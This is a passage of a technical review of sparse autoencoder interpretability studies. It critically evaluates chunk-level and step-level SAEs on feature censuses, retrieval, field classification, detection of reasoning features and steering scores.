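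The neighbouring span predicts 67.7% of the variation between span averages, so the averages contain a great deal of information that lasts beyond one span. How much of this information is about subject matter is uncertain. The Pile mixes program code, legal opinions, scientific papers and web pages, and knowing only which of these a document is would already make its span averages much easier to predict.

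Dividing by a reference makes the scores comparable only if the references are equally demanding. Reconstruction has a perfect reference, since copying the input gives an error of zero. The network is just the best predictor they found among three sizes, and a stronger one would lower Cross-Chunk's score. Joint-Chunk shows a further problem with the normalised score:

| Weight on the neighbour ($\alpha$) | Variance explained, own span | Variance explained, neighbour | Normalised score |
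|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.926 | 0.670 | 0.9355 |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.670 | 0.9350 |
| 1.0 | 0.905 | 0.666 | 0.9367 |
| 1.5 | 0.897 | 0.662 | 0.9378 |

Between the first row and the last, both predictions got worse, yet the normalised score rose because the larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the neighbour, where the SAE is closer to its reference. The separate columns are more useful than this score. With $\alpha = 0.25$, one dictionary reconstructs its own span almost as well as Mean-Chunk does and predicts the neighbour almost as well as the network does.

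### How many features are high-level

Wang and colleagues' census of high-level features covered all five kinds of SAE. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, applied the six-in-ten standard to 1,000 random features from each kind, without being told which SAE each feature came from. Exact words, named entities, boilerplate, markup and programming terms counted as surface patterns.

In samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 38% and 15% to 20%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Joint-Chunk's share of high-level features was between 29.5% and 34.4% with the three larger values of $\alpha$.

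In the T-SAE, 16.8% of the sampled features were high-level, no more than in BatchTopK. The contrastive term applies only to the first fifth of the T-SAE's dictionary, so a random sample dilutes any improvement there. But if half of the features in that fifth had been high-level and the rest had matched BatchTopK, the total would have been about 24%. The census therefore fits the earlier evidence that the contrastive term mostly sorts features instead of making more of them high-level. Counting high-level features separately in the first fifth and the rest of the dictionary would test this.

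The judge may have underestimated the token-level dictionaries because its input didn't include activation values, which would have shown which word in each context activated the feature. For example, a feature that fires on different expressions of regret would be hard to recognise from ten long passages without the relevant phrases marked. Repeating the census with the active tokens highlighted would help, as would having people check a sample of the judgements.

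A similar objection applies more strongly to the interpretability scores, on which Cross-Chunk did better than the token-level SAEs. The model that wrote the feature descriptions was told to treat each 128-token context as one unit and not to look for a trigger token. These instructions ruled out the correct description of a feature that fires on the word "wait". The test measures how well a feature can be described as a property of a passage, which favours SAEs trained on passages.

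### Persistence from one span to the next

Wang and colleagues also measured whether features stay active across adjacent spans. For each feature, they took the share of same-document pairs in which it fired in both spans and subtracted the corresponding share for pairs shuffled across documents. Cross-Chunk had the highest average difference, as expected of an SAE trained to encode what neighbouring spans share.

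The measure depends heavily on how common a feature is. If a feature is active throughout a share $p$ of documents and inactive in the rest, its score is $p - p^2$. A perfect feature for program code, active in 30% of documents, would score 0.21, while a perfect genetics feature, active in 0.1% of documents, would score only about 0.001. Cross-Chunk's lead could therefore come from broad features for format or genre, and the average gives little information about narrow topics.

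Cross-Chunk did at least use its features more evenly than BatchTopK. Activity in its sampled dictionary was as spread out as if 32.5% of the features shared it equally, more than five times the BatchTopK figure. A few very common features evidently dominate the token-level codes, which could also lower their scores in any test that compares whole codes.

### Finding passages with few words in common

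The retrieval test used SAE codes to match a span with another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs with little shared wording and ranked the candidates by the cosine similarity of their whole codes to the given span's. The right span was among the top five 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the T-SAE, the best of the token-level SAEs. Random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time. In one example about volcanic activity, the two passages shared no content words.

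The two spans could have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.1, meaning that they shared no more than a tenth of their combined distinct words. Two spans with 100 distinct words each could still share 18. Most of these would probably be words like "the" and "of", but they could include a name that no other candidate contains.

This is also close to Cross-Chunk's training task, which was to predict a nearby span of the same document. Training spans to predict each other tends to give them similar codes, whatever makes them predictable. The other 748 candidates came from unrelated documents, so language, genre or layout could often be enough to rule them out. A harder test would include other genetics exams among the candidates for a genetics exam, or would require finding passages on the same subject by different writers.

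Classification is a better test of subject matter, because the training used no labels and no examples of two documents on the same subject. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign scientific papers to one of eight fields, then applied it to papers from 2023 or later. Cross-Chunk had the highest accuracy, 82.9%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It was also the most accurate when the classifier was trained on only a few labelled papers per field.

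A second comparison used no trained classifier. It measured how often a paper's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same field, and how often a majority vote among earlier papers gave the right field for a later one.

| SAE | Neighbours from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| T-SAE | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

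Cross-Chunk led by about three percentage points overall. It did much better on quantitative biology, but the token-level SAEs did better on economics and mathematics. Mean-Chunk came last on both measures, even though it had twice as many high-level features as BatchTopK. Pooling alone therefore didn't improve how the codes grouped documents by subject, so Cross-Chunk's gain seems to come from its different target. The results are also evidence that averaging ordinary token features is enough to identify a paper's field fairly well.

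The later papers are new only to the classifier, because the Pile contains scientific papers from the same archive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the papers by date doesn't rule out earlier exposure to that archive.

### Backtracking without "wait"

Wang and colleagues argue that a backtracking feature should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" but not on "Please wait by the entrance". Many of the supposed reasoning features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* would probably fail this test, because inserting a few cue words was enough to activate them.

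The test covered five kinds of reasoning: backtracking, planning, causal explanation, working from an assumption, and generalising from examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of roughly 280 to 420 words for each kind. Wang and colleagues used 400 of the 500 to find the feature in each dictionary that best separated that kind from the other four and from ordinary text. They set each threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents, then held both fixed.

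DeepSeek then rewrote each of the remaining 100 passages in two ways. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but used new wording without the usual cue words. The cue-only version kept certain cue words and the general subject but removed the reasoning.

The Mean-Chunk feature fired on 66% of the 100 cue-free passages, which express backtracking in new words. The features from both token-level SAEs fired on fewer than 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate allowed on ordinary text. The 66% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is small compared with the difference.

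The T-SAE did best on the original passages, but its features evidently depend heavily on the usual wording of reasoning, as the rewritten passages show. Wang and colleagues scored the two rewrites together by averaging the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. Over the five kinds of reasoning, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the T-SAE 25.9%, while Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% with the larger values of $\alpha$.

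A feature that never fired would score 50% on this measure, because it would reject every cue-only passage. The T-SAE scored 25.9%, which means its features fired on cue-only passages about 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones. Joint-Chunk's features fired more often on the cue-free passages, by 18 to 28 points. This is an improvement, but still far from reliable detection of reasoning, and the 66% for backtracking shouldn't be taken as typical of all five kinds of reasoning.

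The test is also harder on the token-level SAEs by design. The rewriting instructions listed words on which the BatchTopK and T-SAE features had fired, and DeepSeek removed these words from the cue-free passages and kept them in the cue-only ones. It didn't do the same for whatever activates the Mean-Chunk feature, which might be a certain way of telling a story about a failed plan. Wang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that people searching for reasoning want to find passages without the usual words. That justifies testing the token-level features this way, but a fair comparison would also include passages designed to mislead the chunk-level features. The search for counterexamples that every ordinary reasoning feature failed could be run on them directly.

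The results also depended on the scoring rule. In the main test, a document counted as detected if the feature passed its threshold on any token, or on any span for chunk-level SAEs. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes over 128-token spans and reset the thresholds, the BatchTopK feature's detection rate for the original backtracking fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection rate for the cue-only passages rose by 24 points. The T-SAE's results changed by no more than five points.

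Mean-Chunk stands out here and Cross-Chunk does not, which is consistent with the difference between their targets. A change of plan can be over within a span, so encoding it does little to help predict the next span. Similarly, giving the neighbour more weight in Joint-Chunk reduced its detection of reasoning in the original passages. Predicting the neighbour probably works well for finding lasting properties of a document but poorly for finding important events within it.

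### Steering towards a description

Mean-Chunk also had the highest steering score. For 1,000 features per SAE, Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction at several strengths while the model wrote up to 32 tokens. A judge rated how far the text moved towards the feature's description ($C$) and how well it stayed coherent ($H$), both from 0 to 100. The score was

$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right),$$

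and each feature kept its best score over all the strengths. Unchanged text scores 50.

This formula penalises damaged text only lightly. Steering that moves the output as far as possible towards the concept still scores 70 if it makes the text unusable. Because only the best of several attempts counts, a feature can also fail at most steering strengths without penalty. These rules were the same for every SAE, so they don't by themselves explain Mean-Chunk's lead. The descriptions might explain it, because they came from the model that had to avoid naming trigger tokens. A token-level feature that reliably makes the model write "wait" would get little credit if its description was about travel plans. Also, 32 tokens are too few to show whether a feature can control the topic or tone of a whole document.

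All of these results come from one layer of one model, and language models wrote the test passages and judged the features. Results could differ at other layers, particularly late ones.

### Encoding what a reasoning step adds

Cross-Chunk keeps what neighbouring passages have in common. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite and tries to encode only what each step of a solution adds to the steps before it.

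Their encoder is a transformer that reads the problem, the earlier steps $C_k$ and the current step $s_k$. Its last hidden state becomes a sparse code $\hat{h}_k$. A second transformer receives the earlier steps and the sparse code, and has to write out the current step token by token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P\big(t_i \mid C_k,\, \hat{h}_k,\, t_{<i}\big) + \lambda \lVert \hat{h}_k \rVert_1 ,$$

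where $t_1, \dots, t_L$ are the tokens of the step. Suppose a step repeats the number 48 from an earlier one. The decoder can already see the 48, so the code needs only to indicate which number to use. The sparsity penalty discourages storing the number again.

The subject of the problem and the task of solving it are usually clear from the earlier steps, so document-level context is among the things this SAE is trained to leave out. Its code is like the new part in TFA in that respect. The code could still capture a change of approach, which is new when it happens.

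Unlike the other SAEs, it reconstructs text instead of activations. Its encoder and decoder start as copies of a small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B) and then train on the new task. A feature may therefore describe something the encoder has learned about reasoning steps, even if the original model does not represent it.

Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the sparse codes to predict properties of each step. For comparison, they used ordinary token features that a transformer combined over each step.

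| Features | Correctness, school problems | Correctness, harder problems | Logical link to earlier steps | Error in predicted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority or average) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 tokens |
| Token-level SAE | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 tokens |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 tokens |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 tokens |

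The step-level SAE's largest gain was in predicting the step's length, and its codes predicted the first word almost as well. The decoder needs both to write out the step, so training directly rewards storing them. Both are properties of wording, so this result is weak evidence of high-level features. The gain on logical links is more relevant. On correctness, the step-level SAE did better on school problems, but the token-level SAE did slightly better on the harder ones.

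Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some awareness of whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment can't establish this, because the encoder receives the finished step. It shows only that a trained encoder can often distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

To check whether the code leaves out the background, they encoded a step from one problem and decoded it after the earlier steps of another. Language models rated how independent the result was of the original background, and the average scores were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. However, the raters were told to give high scores even to nonsense, as long as it didn't repeat the background. The test is therefore good evidence that the code contains little of the background, but it doesn't show that the code preserves the step's new reasoning.

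Many of the features also seem to respond to particular wording. For each feature, Yang and colleagues built a graph of the word patterns that activate it and used those patterns to predict where it would fire. On school mathematics, the predictions had an F1 score of 79%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that each feature has a clear meaning, but a feature that recognised the same step in any wording should be hard to predict from word patterns.
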